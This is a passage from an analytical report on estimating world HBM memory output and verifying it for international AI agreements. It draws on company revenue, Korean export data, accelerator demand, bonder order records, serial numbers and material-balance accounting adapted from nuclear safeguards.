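Two companies may charge different prices for the same generation of HBM. 권 cites an analyst who said that, in talks over 2027 supply, Samsung's HBM4 was selling for between about $4 and the high $4s per gigabit, while some of SK Hynix's had risen only to the low $3s. Neither company has confirmed these prices. If they are right, applying SK Hynix's price to Samsung's revenue would overstate Samsung's gigabytes by between 20% and 50%. Anyone estimating output from revenue therefore needs a separate price for each company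 and generation, but contracts usually keep those prices private.

Revenue can be a very misleading measure of volume. In the wider DRAM market, higher prices produced almost all of the revenue growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026. According to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), Counterpoint found that world DRAM revenue that quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while bits shipped grew by only about 4%.

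Stack sizes are changing too. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix executives discussed customers who want to move from 12-high to 8-high stacks. These customers can't get enough HBM, so they want to spread the same capacity over more stacks and build more accelerators. An 8-high HBM4E stack with 4 GB dies would hold 32 GB, compared with 36 GB for a 12-high HBM4 stack. The same number of gigabytes would then fill 12.5% more stacks, and the same number of memory dies would fill 50% more. Dividing total gigabytes by 36 would therefore undercount the 8-high stacks.

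### What Korean export records add

Counterpoint estimates that Samsung and SK Hynix together took 83% of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so South Korean customs data cover most of the market. The data come out monthly, well before the companies publish their accounts. In October 2026, Bernstein used the data to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. If those estimates are right, Samsung overtook SK Hynix for the first time in the current HBM boom.

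Bernstein separated the two companies by province, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. It used exports from South Chungcheong, where Samsung packages its HBM, for Samsung's figure, and exports from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, where SK Hynix has its plants, for SK Hynix's. SK Hynix's two provinces exported almost twice as much HBM in September as in August. September exports from Samsung's province were 11% below their June level.

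The province is only a proxy for the company. Samsung also has plants in Gyeonggi, including Pyeongtaek, where it is preparing its hybrid bonding line. If Samsung began exporting finished stacks from there, Bernstein's rule would count them as SK Hynix's.

The product category is another source of error. 박 (2026), in *D램 324%·낸드 338%↑…메모리 슈퍼사이클 숫자로 확인*, notes that Korean export statistics report HBM within a wider category, multi-chip packages. That category also includes packages of ordinary memory for devices such as phones, so an analyst has to estimate how much of it is HBM. The HBM share might also differ between provinces.

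Customs data also record when goods cross the border, which may not be when the company books a sale. Malaysia received 22% of Korea's HBM exports in September, and Bernstein thinks much of that came from SK Hynix. If those stacks went to a warehouse or packaging plant to await a buyer, the revenue might appear in a later quarter. Korean records also don't cover Micron's output, because Micron has no HBM plants in Korea.

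An analyst could in principle use the weights in customs records to count HBM stacks without needing a price. If the data were clean, dividing the total weight by the weight of one stack would give the number of stacks. Epoch AI uses a standard footprint of 11 by 11 millimetres for a stack. At HBM4's height of 775 micrometres, a solid silicon stack of that size would weigh about 0.22 grams, so 25 million would weigh about 5.5 tonnes.

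The export data don't seem clean enough yet to count HBM by weight. In September, Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per unit of weight as SK Hynix's. Bernstein took this as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 had become more competitive, although 권 cautions that it doesn't mean Samsung's prices were four times higher. No reported difference in HBM prices comes close to fourfold. Most of the gap more likely comes from different amounts of other products or packing material in the two companies' figures, either of which would make a count by weight unreliable.

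### Two world totals for one quarter

The second quarter of 2026 is a useful test because Bernstein's export estimate and Counterpoint's market shares both cover it. Bernstein's third-quarter figures were 33% higher than the previous quarter for Samsung and 11% higher for SK Hynix, so dividing them by 1.33 and 1.11 gives the second-quarter figures. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports Counterpoint's shares for the second quarter. Epoch AI's formula should then give the same figure for the world market whether the analyst starts from Samsung or SK Hynix.

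| | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, third quarter | $8.7 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Growth from second quarter | 33% | 11% |
| Implied second-quarter revenue | $6.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Counterpoint share, second quarter | 33% | 50% |
| Implied world market | $19.8 billion | $13.7 billion |

The larger total is 45% above the smaller, even though both sources measure HBM revenue for April to June. Counterpoint also forecasts full-year 2026 shipment shares of 32% for Samsung and 47% for SK Hynix. Using those shares with revenue would be incorrect and would leave nearly the same gap. Rounding in the published percentages changes each total by less than 2%.

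Counterpoint and Bernstein disagree mainly about how much HBM SK Hynix sold relative to Samsung. Counterpoint's shares imply that SK Hynix sold about one and a half times as much as Samsung, while Bernstein's figures imply that it sold only 5% more.

Combining the figures for Samsung and SK Hynix avoids part of this problem. Dividing Bernstein's figure for their combined revenue, $13.4 billion, by Counterpoint's figure for their combined share, 83%, gives a world market of about $16 billion. This result would still be correct if Bernstein had the right total for Korea but divided it wrongly between the provinces. For Counterpoint's individual shares to be correct too, about $1.2 billion of the revenue Bernstein attributed to Samsung would have to belong to SK Hynix.

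Later evidence fits that explanation fairly well. Counterpoint reported that world HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly double that of a year earlier. Epoch AI put the earlier quarter at $9.5 billion, so the new total would be a little under $19 billion. Bernstein's two estimates add up to $16.3 billion, which implies a similar world total of $19.9 billion if Micron kept its 18% share from the second quarter. If the whole market grew 22% from the second quarter, as in Bernstein's combined estimates, the lower total implies a second-quarter market of about $15 billion.

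Samsung's results suggest that Bernstein's figure for the company is too high. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, reports that Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled in the third quarter and reached 60% of its HBM revenue. If Samsung's HBM revenue was $8.7 billion, as Bernstein estimates, HBM4 brought in $5.2 billion. But 장 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM4 출하 4개월여 만에 매출 10억 달러 돌파*, reported on 23 June that Samsung's HBM4 sales since February had just passed $1 billion, so second-quarter HBM4 revenue was probably about that much. Bernstein's figure would therefore require a roughly fivefold increase. "More than tripled" doesn't rule that out, but Samsung would probably have described a fivefold increase in stronger terms. A fourfold increase would put Samsung's HBM revenue at about $6.7 billion.

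Samsung also said it believed its share of the HBM market had already caught up with its share of the DRAM market. Counterpoint put Samsung's DRAM share at 38% for the third quarter (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). The same share of an HBM market of just under $19 billion is about $7 billion, close to the result from the HBM4 figures.

SK Hynix's results are less helpful. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report total revenue of 104.6 trillion won for the quarter but no HBM revenue. They also report that the company expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in the fourth quarter.

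A second-quarter market of $15 billion to $16 billion therefore looks most likely, which would make Bernstein's total roughly right but its figure for Samsung too high. This conclusion is tentative because it depends on a press report of Samsung's HBM4 sales, the company's own view of its market share, and a growth rate from one firm applied to a starting figure from another.

At $13.92 per gigabyte and 36 GB per stack, the low total of $13.7 billion corresponds to 27 million stacks and the high total of $19.8 billion to 40 million. The difference of about 12 million stacks would equip 1.5 million accelerators with eight stacks each, equal to a third of the 4.5 million chips worldwide that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner. Even the narrower range of $15 billion to $16 billion leaves an uncertainty of 2 million stacks in a single quarter, enough for 250,000 accelerators, and a company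 could divert that many stacks without this kind of estimate revealing it.

### Working back from accelerators

The demand check starts from the other end of the supply chain. An analyst counts the accelerators and works out how many stacks went into them:

stacks used = accelerators × stacks per accelerator ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield, the share of packaged accelerators that pass testing, belongs in the formula because the memory in a failed package is usually lost. A million working Blackwell Ultras contain 8 million stacks, but making them would use 8.42 million at a packaging yield of 95% and 8.89 million at 90%. Epoch AI puts yields at 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, the older version of TSMC's packaging, and somewhat lower for CoWoS-L, the version Blackwell uses. An error of a few points in the yield affects the estimate much less than an error in the number of accelerators.

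That number is hard to get because chip designers report revenue for whole divisions rather than unit sales. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPU accelerators in early 2026 shows how many assumptions the calculation can require. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, had forecast $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue for one quarter. Epoch AI subtracted 40% for networking chips and assigned 85% of the remainder to Google, which left $5.46 billion. It then converted that revenue into about 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% confidence interval from 261,000 to 628,000. The demand check may not need a memory price to count stacks, but accelerator prices are similarly difficult to estimate.

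Epoch AI makes its comparison in dollars to match its supply series. It multiplies the number of accelerators by the gigabytes of memory in each and by the price per gigabyte, then divides by packaging yield.

The analyst next has to date memory use earlier than accelerator sales, because packaging plants use the stacks weeks before the accelerators are sold. Epoch AI assumes a delay of eight weeks, so it assigns two-thirds of the memory in each quarter's accelerators to the previous quarter and one-third to the same quarter. Suppose a designer sells 900,000 accelerators in one quarter and 1.2 million in the next. The first quarter's memory use would then cover a third of the 900,000 and two-thirds of the 1.2 million, or 1.1 million accelerators. With eight stacks each and no packaging losses, that is 8.8 million stacks, compared with 7.2 million without the adjustment. In a growing market,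 an analyst who ignores the delay will underestimate memory use.

The eight weeks cover only the time from packaging to sale. A stack may have waited at the memory plant or in the buyer's warehouse before packaging began, so it could have been made considerably more than eight weeks before the sale.

Estimating output for the most recent quarter requires accelerator sales from a quarter that hasn't ended yet. Forecasts can fill the gap, but they change. 이 (2026), in *[GAM] 세미애널리시스, AI 칩·HBM 전망 대폭 하향...엔비디아 직격* reports that SemiAnalysis sharply cut its forecasts for AI chips and HBM in November 2026. Epoch AI instead used the inventory on NVIDIA's balance sheet at the end of January 2026, which was worth $21.4 billion at cost, made up of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones.

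The finished accelerators in NVIDIA's inventory already contain HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the unfinished ones have reached packaging and therefore contain it too. The raw materials include stacks that NVIDIA has bought but not yet used. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of the inventory to data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA's AI accelerators, and assumes that HBM makes up about half of the raw materials for them, with a range from 30% to 70%. The midpoints give about $1.4 billion of HBM, or 2.8 million stacks at $13.92 per gigabyte and 36 GB each. The full ranges give 1.6 million to 4.2 million stacks. NVIDIA's published accounts don't list what the raw materials are, so they can't narrow this estimate.

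Sales figures also miss the HBM in accelerators that stay unsold for a long time. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably waiting for permission to sell them in China. They contained almost 99 million GB of HBM. Epoch AI also adds back 600,000 to 700,000 H20 accelerators that NVIDIA made for China and then wrote off when the United States restricted their export in April 2025.

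Adding inventory to sales can easily count the same memory twice. When Epoch AI made its estimate, AMD had already published its results for the first quarter of 2026, and that quarter's sales would have included most chips that were unfinished at the end of 2025. Epoch AI therefore left out AMD's unfinished chips and added only finished ones that were still unsold at the end of March, along with some memory in raw materials. Its estimate of Google's and Amazon's memory use is probably too low, because their manufacturing partners hold the stock and it doesn't appear on the two companies' balance sheets.

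After these adjustments, Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used about $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025, out of a supply of $35 billion. TrendForce's estimate for NVIDIA is similar, at 68% of the market compared with Epoch AI's 69%. But the four companies' shares add up to 95% in TrendForce's figures and 90% in Epoch AI's. The unexplained remainder, which an inspector would care about most, is therefore $1.75 billion using TrendForce's shares and $3.5 billion using Epoch AI's.

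The remainder is also sensitive to the assumed HBM prices. If Epoch AI's prices were 10% too high, the four designers would have used $28.6 billion of HBM, and the remainder would grow from $3.5 billion to $6.4 billion. The supply figure would not change, since it comes from reported revenue. Epoch AI warns against reading the remainder as unused capacity, because it can also contain purchases by other designers, stocks held by manufacturing partners and errors in the model.

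### Seven million stacks in one month

Inventories can make a large difference, as they did in the final quarter of 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December alone, just before new American export controls ended such sales. Epoch AI assumes that most were 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, because Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator has 64 GB of that memory in four stacks. Seven million such stacks hold 112 million GB and, at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the value at about $1.4 billion.

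In Epoch AI's demand model, the four American designers' demand that quarter leaves over a third of the $7.5 billion market, about $2.65 billion, unexplained. The Chinese shipment would account for between half and two-thirds of this gap. In the next quarter, with the controls in force, the gap fell to about $940 million. This supports the account of stockpiling, but it can't confirm the figure of 7 million stacks, which comes from a single firm. If each stack had held 24 GB, 7 million of them would have been worth $2.0 billion to $2.5 billion and would have filled nearly the whole gap, leaving very little for any other buyer.

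An estimate based only on accelerators sold that quarter would have missed these stacks. To get from memory use to production, the analyst has to include the change in stocks:

stacks made = stacks used in packaging + increase in unused stocks

The stocks include those held by memory companies, packaging plants and chip designers. The December shipment moved stacks from Samsung to chip designers, so it doesn't show when Samsung made them. HBM2E was already an old generation, and some of the stacks may have been in storage for months. The fall in Epoch AI's market series from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion in early 2025 could therefore reflect the end of the rush to buy rather than a drop in production.

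The stockpile also complicates later counts. Seven million stacks could equip 1.75 million accelerators with four stacks each, like the Ascend 910B, or 875,000 with eight, like the 910C. Any that Huawei built in 2025 or 2026 would raise the demand estimate for those years without any matching new production. A demand check can in principle reveal an unknown HBM maker, because the world's accelerators would contain more stacks than the known companies had sold. But an analyst who found such an excess in China would first need to know how much of the stockpile was left, which Chinese buyers have not published.

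## Estimating the most that the installed bonders could produce

Revenue and accelerator sales can show roughly how many stacks the memory companies sold. A list of their bonders can show the most they could have made, without any assumption about prices or unsold stock. If a plant has enough bonders to make 20 million stacks a year and its owner declares 12 million, the plant could have made up to 8 million more in secret. If the owner declares 25 million, either the declaration or the list of bonders is wrong.

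### From machines to stacks

The calculation multiplies the machines by their working speed, then allows for the height of the stacks and for failures:

good stacks per year = machines × die placements per hour × hours × uptime ÷ dies per stack × stack yield

A die placement is one memory die set on a stack, whether the machine bonds it permanently or only fixes it in place for later heating. "Hours" are the hours per year that the plant schedules its machines to run, and uptime is the share of those hours they spend placing dies. Dies per stack includes only memory dies, because the base die is usually already part of the wafer on which the machine builds the stack. Stack yield is the share of started stacks that pass the final test.

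For example, 100 machines that each place 500 dies an hour, scheduled for 8,000 hours a year with 80% uptime, would make 320 million placements. That is enough for 26.7 million 12-high stacks, of which 18.7 million would be good at a stack yield of 70%.

At the same yield, the same machines would make 14 million good 16-high stacks. If each die stores 3 GB, the total memory is 672 million GB at either height. In practice, the taller stacks would probably have a lower yield. If failed joints caused all the losses in the 12-high stacks, each joint would succeed about 97% of the time. Only 62% of 16-high stacks would then pass, leaving 12.4 million.

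### How fast a bonder works

Some of the most detailed public figures on bonder speed are ten years old. *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a conference presentation by Kulicke & Soffa, gives rates of at least 900 to 1,100 dies an hour for processes then in use. It also describes a process that takes 6.9 seconds per die and makes about 1,000 placements an hour. One bonding head could make only 522 placements an hour at that speed, so the figure of 1,000 must be for a machine with two heads.

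Heating and cooling the head took 71% of the cycle in the presentation's example of bonding with film. Plants normally cooled the head to 80°C before it picked up the next die, because the film becomes sticky when warm. Kulicke & Soffa developed a way to handle the film at 150°C, which raised the rate of a two-head machine from 1,236 dies an hour to 1,726.

SemiAnalysis estimated 500 to 1,000 dies an hour for advanced TC bonders in 2022. The 500 in the example is at the low end of the published rates and might suit a slow film process or a machine with one head.

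Advertised speeds can be much higher than production speeds. Kulicke & Soffa's 2015 specification for one type of bonder lists a "sprint" rate of 3,000 dies an hour with two heads. No plant could exceed a limit based on that rate, but the limit would be too high to be very informative.

### Which input matters most

A 10% error in any input changes the estimate by roughly 10%, so the least certain inputs matter most. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the 12-high example. The placement rates come from the published figures above, and the other ranges are illustrative.

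| Input | Range | Good stacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Placements per hour | 500 to 1,726 | 18.7 million to 64.4 million |
| Dies per stack | 16 to 8 | 14.0 million to 28.0 million |
| Stack yield | 50% to 90% | 13.3 million to 24.0 million |
| Machines | 80 to 120 | 14.9 million to 22.4 million |
| Uptime | 60% to 90% | 14.0 million to 21.0 million |
| Scheduled hours | 7,000 to 8,760 | 16.3 million to 20.4 million |

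The placement rate affects the estimate far more than any other input. Stack height has the next largest effect, but an analyst can usually learn it from the products a company sells.

The example's answer of 18.7 million is also not an upper limit, because a plant could do better than 80% uptime or 70% yield. An inspector who wants a number that no plant could exceed has to use the best possible value for every input. With 1,726 placements an hour, no downtime all year and no failed stacks, the 100 machines could make 126 million 12-high stacks, nearly seven times the example's answer. Any useful limit lies between these two figures, and choosing it requires evidence about the machines and the plant.

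### Building a machine list from orders

SK Hynix is a good company to try this on because the press follows its bonder orders closely. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor, HBM TC Bonder SK Hynix Cumulative Orders 358.7 Billion Won* adds up Hanmi's announced orders from the second half of 2023 to June 2024. For the most recent large order, in June 2026, Hanmi's regulatory filing gave the buyer, the machine model, the value and a delivery deadline of 2 September, according to *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order* (Hong, 2026). Industry watchers estimated the order at 14 or 15 machines by dividing its value by a typical price of 3 billion won.

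The table applies the same price to the Hanmi and Hanwha orders. The ASMPT figures are those that TrendForce relayed from The Elec.

| Date of orders | Vendor | Value | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to June 2024 | Hanmi | 358.7 billion won | about 120 |
| October 2024 | ASMPT | not reported | dozens |
| March to May 2025 | Hanwha | 80.5 billion won | about 27 |
| May 2025 | Hanmi | 42.8 billion won | about 14 |
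| November 2025 | ASMPT | about 30 billion won | 7 |
| June 2026 | Hanmi | 44.2 billion won | about 15 |

If "dozens" means 40, SK Hynix bought about 200 machines from Hanmi and ASMPT. At the example's uptime, yield and rate of 500 placements an hour, those machines could make 37 million 12-high stacks a year. Bernstein estimates SK Hynix's HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $7.6 billion. At $13.92 per gigabyte and 36 GB per stack, that is about 15 million stacks, or an annual rate of 61 million. To make that many, the machines would need to place about 810 dies an hour, which is well within the published range. This suggests that 500 placements an hour is too low for SK Hynix, though the comparison is rough because the price and the machine count are both uncertain.

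Micron's list is harder to build. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) relays a report that Micron had ordered around 50 TC bonders from Hanmi, after receiving dozens in 2024. Fifty machines would add 9.3 million stacks a year at the example's rate. TrendForce also reported a 22.6 billion won contract between the two companies in April 2024. That would buy only seven or eight machines at 3 billion won each, so the other machines delivered that year probably came from orders without a published value. Even complete records from Hanmi would omit some of Micron's bonders, because Micron was already buying from Shinkawa, a Japanese company now part of Yamaha Robotics.

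Samsung's subsidiary SEMES delivered nearly 100 TC bonders in the year to June 2024, according to TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix Energizes Korea's TC Bonder* (2024). Samsung was also buying from the Japanese companies Shinkawa and Toray. Toray isn't named in the 2025 market shares, but its older machines may still be running.

A vendor's production capacity limits how many bonders it can add to the world's total each year. Hanmi could make 264 TC bonders a year in 2024 and planned to raise that to 420 in 2025. Its revenue gives a tighter limit. If all 576.7 billion won of its 2025 revenue had come from TC bonders at 3 billion won each, it would have sold 192.

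### What the order records leave out

Small orders can stay out of public filings because a company on South Korea's main stock market has to disclose a single supply contract only if it is worth at least 5% of the previous year's sales (이, 2026, *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*). For Hanmi in 2026, that is about 28.8 billion won. A customer could therefore order nine machines at 3 billion won each without triggering a disclosure, and nine machines could make 1.7 million stacks a year in the example. The threshold rises with Hanmi's sales. If its 2026 sales reach the 785 billion won that one brokerage forecast, a single order for 13 machines could go undisclosed in 2027.

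Trade records could fill some of these gaps for exports, but they don't cover the machines that Hanmi sells to SK Hynix's Korean plants or that SEMES sells to Samsung's, because those machines never cross a border.

Public orders also rarely show how many bonding heads a machine has. ASMPT's machines at SK Hynix have two, but Hanmi's patents cover a design with two modules and four heads, according to *한미반도체 VS 한화세미텍, TC본더 특허분쟁 조정 돌입…재판 연기* (권, 2026). If half of SK Hynix's roughly 50 HBM4 bonders were ASMPT machines and half were four-head Hanmi machines, they would have about 150 heads. At 500 placements an hour per head, they could make 28 million good 12-high stacks a year, compared with 9.3 million if each machine made only 500 placements an hour in total.

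A plant may scrap an old bonder or sell it to another company, but a list built from orders would still place it with the first buyer. The SK Hynix list also starts in 2023, so it would miss any bonders SK Hynix bought earlier, and Hanmi launched its first TC bonder in 2016. Vendors' service records would help track the machines, but a company that secretly resold one could stop asking for service.

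Forecast orders need particular care. SK Hynix, for example, was expected to order about 100 machines in March 2026, but Hong reports that Hanmi's sales for January to March fell 65.5% from a year earlier, and its June order was for only about 15 machines. ASMPT or Hanwha may have supplied others, but the reported plan alone would not justify adding 100 machines to the list.

### Machines that add less output than expected

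Installed bonders may be idle, as Hanwha's were at SK Hynix in December 2025. Including those roughly 27 machines would have added 5 million stacks a year to an estimate of actual output. They still belong in the upper limit because SK Hynix could start using them.

Some bonders make products other than HBM. ASMPT reports more than 500 of its TC bonders in mass production worldwide but doesn't divide them between HBM and other chips. Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a paper from the company, describes the same machine family as suitable for CPUs, GPUs and stacked memory. If all 500 made HBM, they would produce 93 million stacks a year under the example's assumptions, close to world sales at the rate estimated for late 2025.

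Hanmi's sales are becoming harder to interpret for the same reason. In 2026 it began supplying a Taiwanese foundry with bonders that assemble AI processors. 이 reports an order of at least ten machines, worth an estimated amount just below the disclosure threshold, but neither the customer's name nor the order's exact size is public. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Hanmi showed five systems for this kind of packaging in October. Edaily's *한미반도체, 3분기 영업익 908억…"연간 최대 실적 전망* (2026) attributes Hanmi's growth partly to new equipment and to more customers abroad. Dividing Hanmi's total revenue by the price of an HBM bonder would therefore overstate the number of HBM machines it sold.

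A slower step elsewhere on the line may also limit the bonders' output. Suppose each wafer provides 500 good memory dies. The 100 machines in the example would need about 53,000 wafers a month to run at full capacity. If the plant could process only 40,000, it would make at most 14 million good 12-high stacks a year, and adding bonders wouldn't raise that limit. Floor space can also limit output. In April 2025 TrendForce relayed a report that SK Hynix's HBM production space was nearly full and hard to expand. An inspector should calculate a limit for each major step and use the lowest.

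Upgrades cause the opposite error, because they raise output without adding a machine to the list. Kulicke & Soffa's change in film handling increased the placement rate by 40%. A similar change to 100 existing machines would have the same effect as buying 40 more. The list should therefore record each machine's software, heads and process, and an inspector would have to update it whenever these change.

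### Why a shortage makes the estimate better

In July 2026 Hanmi warned of a possible shortage of chipmaking equipment from 2027. *한미반도체, '창사 최대' 8공장 추진…AI 반도체 슈퍼사이클 선제 대응* (박, 2026) reports that the warning came in a regulatory filing announcing Hanmi's plans to buy an eighth plant of more than 16,500 square metres. Pulse 2.0's *HANMI Semiconductor To Invest $91.4 Million In Plant 8* adds that equipment delivery times had already lengthened.

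Hanmi has an interest in predicting strong demand, and the filing was a plan for raising the company's value. Orders can also pause quickly, as they did in Hanmi's weak first quarter. But customers were buying again by June, and Hanmi is spending money on the new plant, so the warning deserves some weight.

When bonders are scarce, memory companies have a strong reason to run every machine they own, so actual output stays close to the limit. In the example, if the machines placed dies for 75% to 85% of their scheduled hours, they would make 17.5 million to 19.8 million good stacks. With surplus machines, that share might be anywhere from 40% to 85%, and the range would widen to between 9.3 million and 19.8 million. An equally accurate machine list would therefore be much less useful for estimating output when there is a surplus.

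This method works only if bonders are the scarcest part of the line. A company that is short of memory wafers will leave bonders idle, even when vendors can't make enough bonders to meet demand. A bonder shortage also gives companies a reason to speed up their machines, keep old ones running and buy used ones, so the placement rates and the list of installed bonders would need more frequent checks.

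### How hybrid bonding changes the formula

The same formula applies to die-to-wafer hybrid bonding, but with a separate machine count, placement rate and yield. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) gives rates of about 1,600 dies an hour for Kinex, which Besi developed with Applied Materials, and nearly 2,000 for Besi's own Chameo machines. NHanced (2025), an American packaging company that bought a Besi system, also quotes up to 2,000. These are rated speeds, and production of tall memory stacks may well be slower.

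The output of Samsung's planned line of about 50 hybrid bonders would depend heavily on yield. At 2,000 placements an hour and the example's hours and uptime, the machines could start 40 million 16-high stacks a year if they made only HBM. If 99% of joints succeeded, 34 million stacks would survive bonding, compared with about 18 million at 95%.

The list of machines may also be harder to complete. Raaijmakers (2026), in *Besi leads hybrid-bonding race, with twenty players chasing*, counts twenty hybrid bonding platforms in development worldwide. Many may never be used on an HBM production line, but an inspector would have to check.

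Wafer-to-wafer bonding needs a different formula, because each operation joins hundreds of dies:

good stacks per year = machines × wafer bonds per hour × hours × uptime ÷ bonds per stack × stacks per wafer × stack yield

Suppose one wafer bonder makes 10 wafer bonds an hour, each wafer has 500 dies, and a 12-high stack needs 12 bonds, including the one to the base wafer. With the same hours and uptime, the machine could start 2.7 million stacks a year. If 95% of the memory dies are good, as in the earlier wafer-to-wafer example, 1.4 million of those stacks would have no bad memory dies. One TC bonder in the earlier example makes about 187,000 good stacks a year. Overlooking one wafer bonder could therefore cause as large an error as overlooking seven or eight TC bonders.

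## Verifying a declared count inside the memory plants

Analysts outside a plant have to guess how fast its bonders run and how many stacks fail. If an agreement required memory companies to declare their output and admit inspectors, the inspectors could check both figures in the plant's records. They would have to find out whether the declared output was true, and a company or government might be trying to hide part of it.

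Many of the records needed to verify a declared count already exist, because memory companies test and number their stacks and ship them as separate units. Registering plants with an outside body, admitting foreign inspectors and reconciling the records are still proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international AI agreements and found that six include tracking chip production but only three include inspecting chip plants.

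Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give one of the fullest lists of possible measures. They rate inspection and continuous monitoring of chip plants, including inventory audits, as "highly feasible", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and think it could be in place within a year. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to 9/11 and have low confidence in most of their ratings. Their measures are for AI chips in general, so some need adapting for HBM.

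### From a list of plants to a numbered stack

Inspectors first need a list of every site that stacks or tests HBM. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which the main firms in the chip supply chain register their production sites with a central verifier. For HBM, the registry should list buildings as well as companies, because a company such as Samsung may have HBM lines in more than one province. Scher and Thiergart would use satellite images, human sources and other intelligence to look for undeclared plants.

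Idle plants should stay on the list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, distinguishes a plant that has merely shut down, and could restart quickly, from one that is decommissioned. Under its *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a plant counts as decommissioned only once its essential equipment is gone or no longer works. By the same rule, an idle HBM line would stay on the list until its owner removed or disabled the bonders.

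The next step is to register the bonders, because their number limits how much HBM a plant can produce. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a similar scheme for chip plants, though not as a policy recommendation. Each plant would report its chip-making machines, inspectors would search for undeclared ones, and monitors at the gates would watch for machines entering or leaving. Toolmakers would file reports too. For HBM, inspectors could check the serial numbers of the bonders that Hanmi or ASMPT delivered against those on the factory floor.

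Inspectors would also compare the wafers that enter the stacking line with the stacks that leave it. A company that declares 10 million good 12-high stacks a year at a stack yield of 70% must have started about 14.3 million stacks, which contain 171 million memory dies. Its bonders should have logged at least that many placements. If each wafer provides 500 good dies, the company must have used about 343,000 wafers.

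A small error in the number of good dies per wafer can hide many stacks. If the true number were 505, the company would have 1.7 million undeclared dies, enough to start 143,000 more stacks and finish 100,000 good ones. It would also need 143,000 more base dies, so an outside foundry's delivery records could expose the difference.

Most of the records for this comparison exist. A presentation by Kevin Tran of SK Hynix shows tests on the wafers before stacking and more tests on the finished stack, including one for speed. ServeTheHome explains that SK Hynix tests every stack before packaging so that a bad one doesn't waste an expensive interposer.

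Stacks also already have electronic serial numbers. An early HBM standard from JEDEC, JESD235A, requires a read-only register with a unique 34-bit number (about 17 billion possible values). The register also holds codes for the manufacturer and plant, the year and week of production, and the memory density. Anyone with access to the stack's test port can read it without erasing the stored data. Vatsal Patel (2024) writes in *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* that every generation from the first HBM to HBM3 has had this port. Micron also laser-engraves a traceability number on its memory components. The electronic number is more useful to an inspector, though, because a cooler may cover a surface mark once the stack is in an accelerator.

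Serial numbers can expose undeclared production if a central register lists every declared stack. An unlisted number found anywhere is then evidence that someone has secretly made or renumbered a stack. However, the memory company writes the numbers itself and could give two stacks the same one. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers won't withstand a determined opponent. For AI chips, they suggest a secret cryptographic key or a physical feature that is very hard to copy, and they think this would take one to three years. In HBM, the base die would be a natural place for the key.

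### Following stacks to the packaging plant

The memory company's own count ends when a stack leaves for packaging, often at another company. Micron shipped HBM2E as tested stacks, and its customers had to hire contractors to package them with processors. Scher and Thiergart propose a chain of custody, in which firms document every transfer of a component and every period of storage.

Inspectors wouldn't have to follow every unit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the location and owner of random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections and perhaps cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. The same approach could work for memory stacks. If a memory company lists 100,000 stacks in a shipment and the packaging plant logs 99,900, inspectors have 100 serial numbers to trace.

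The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips and would let inspectors watch the transfer. But it defines AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI computation, which probably leaves out a loose memory stack. The treaty's technical annexes would need to cover stacks explicitly.

The packaging plant should also record which stacks go into which accelerator and which packages fail. Otherwise it could hide finished accelerators by understating its yield. Ten million stacks are enough for 1.25 million accelerators with eight stacks each. If the plant declared a packaging yield of 90% but achieved 95%, it would have 62,500 undeclared working accelerators.

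### Balancing the account

Nuclear inspectors reconcile records like these with a material balance, an account that compares what entered a plant with what left, what went to scrap and what remains in stock. The IAEA glossary gives the formula, here in plain words:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The opening and closing stocks come from physical counts. Suppose a warehouse starts the year with 300,000 finished stacks, receives 10 million and ships 9.9 million. It should have 400,000 left. If inspectors find 399,000, they have to explain 1,000 missing stacks, enough for 125 accelerators.

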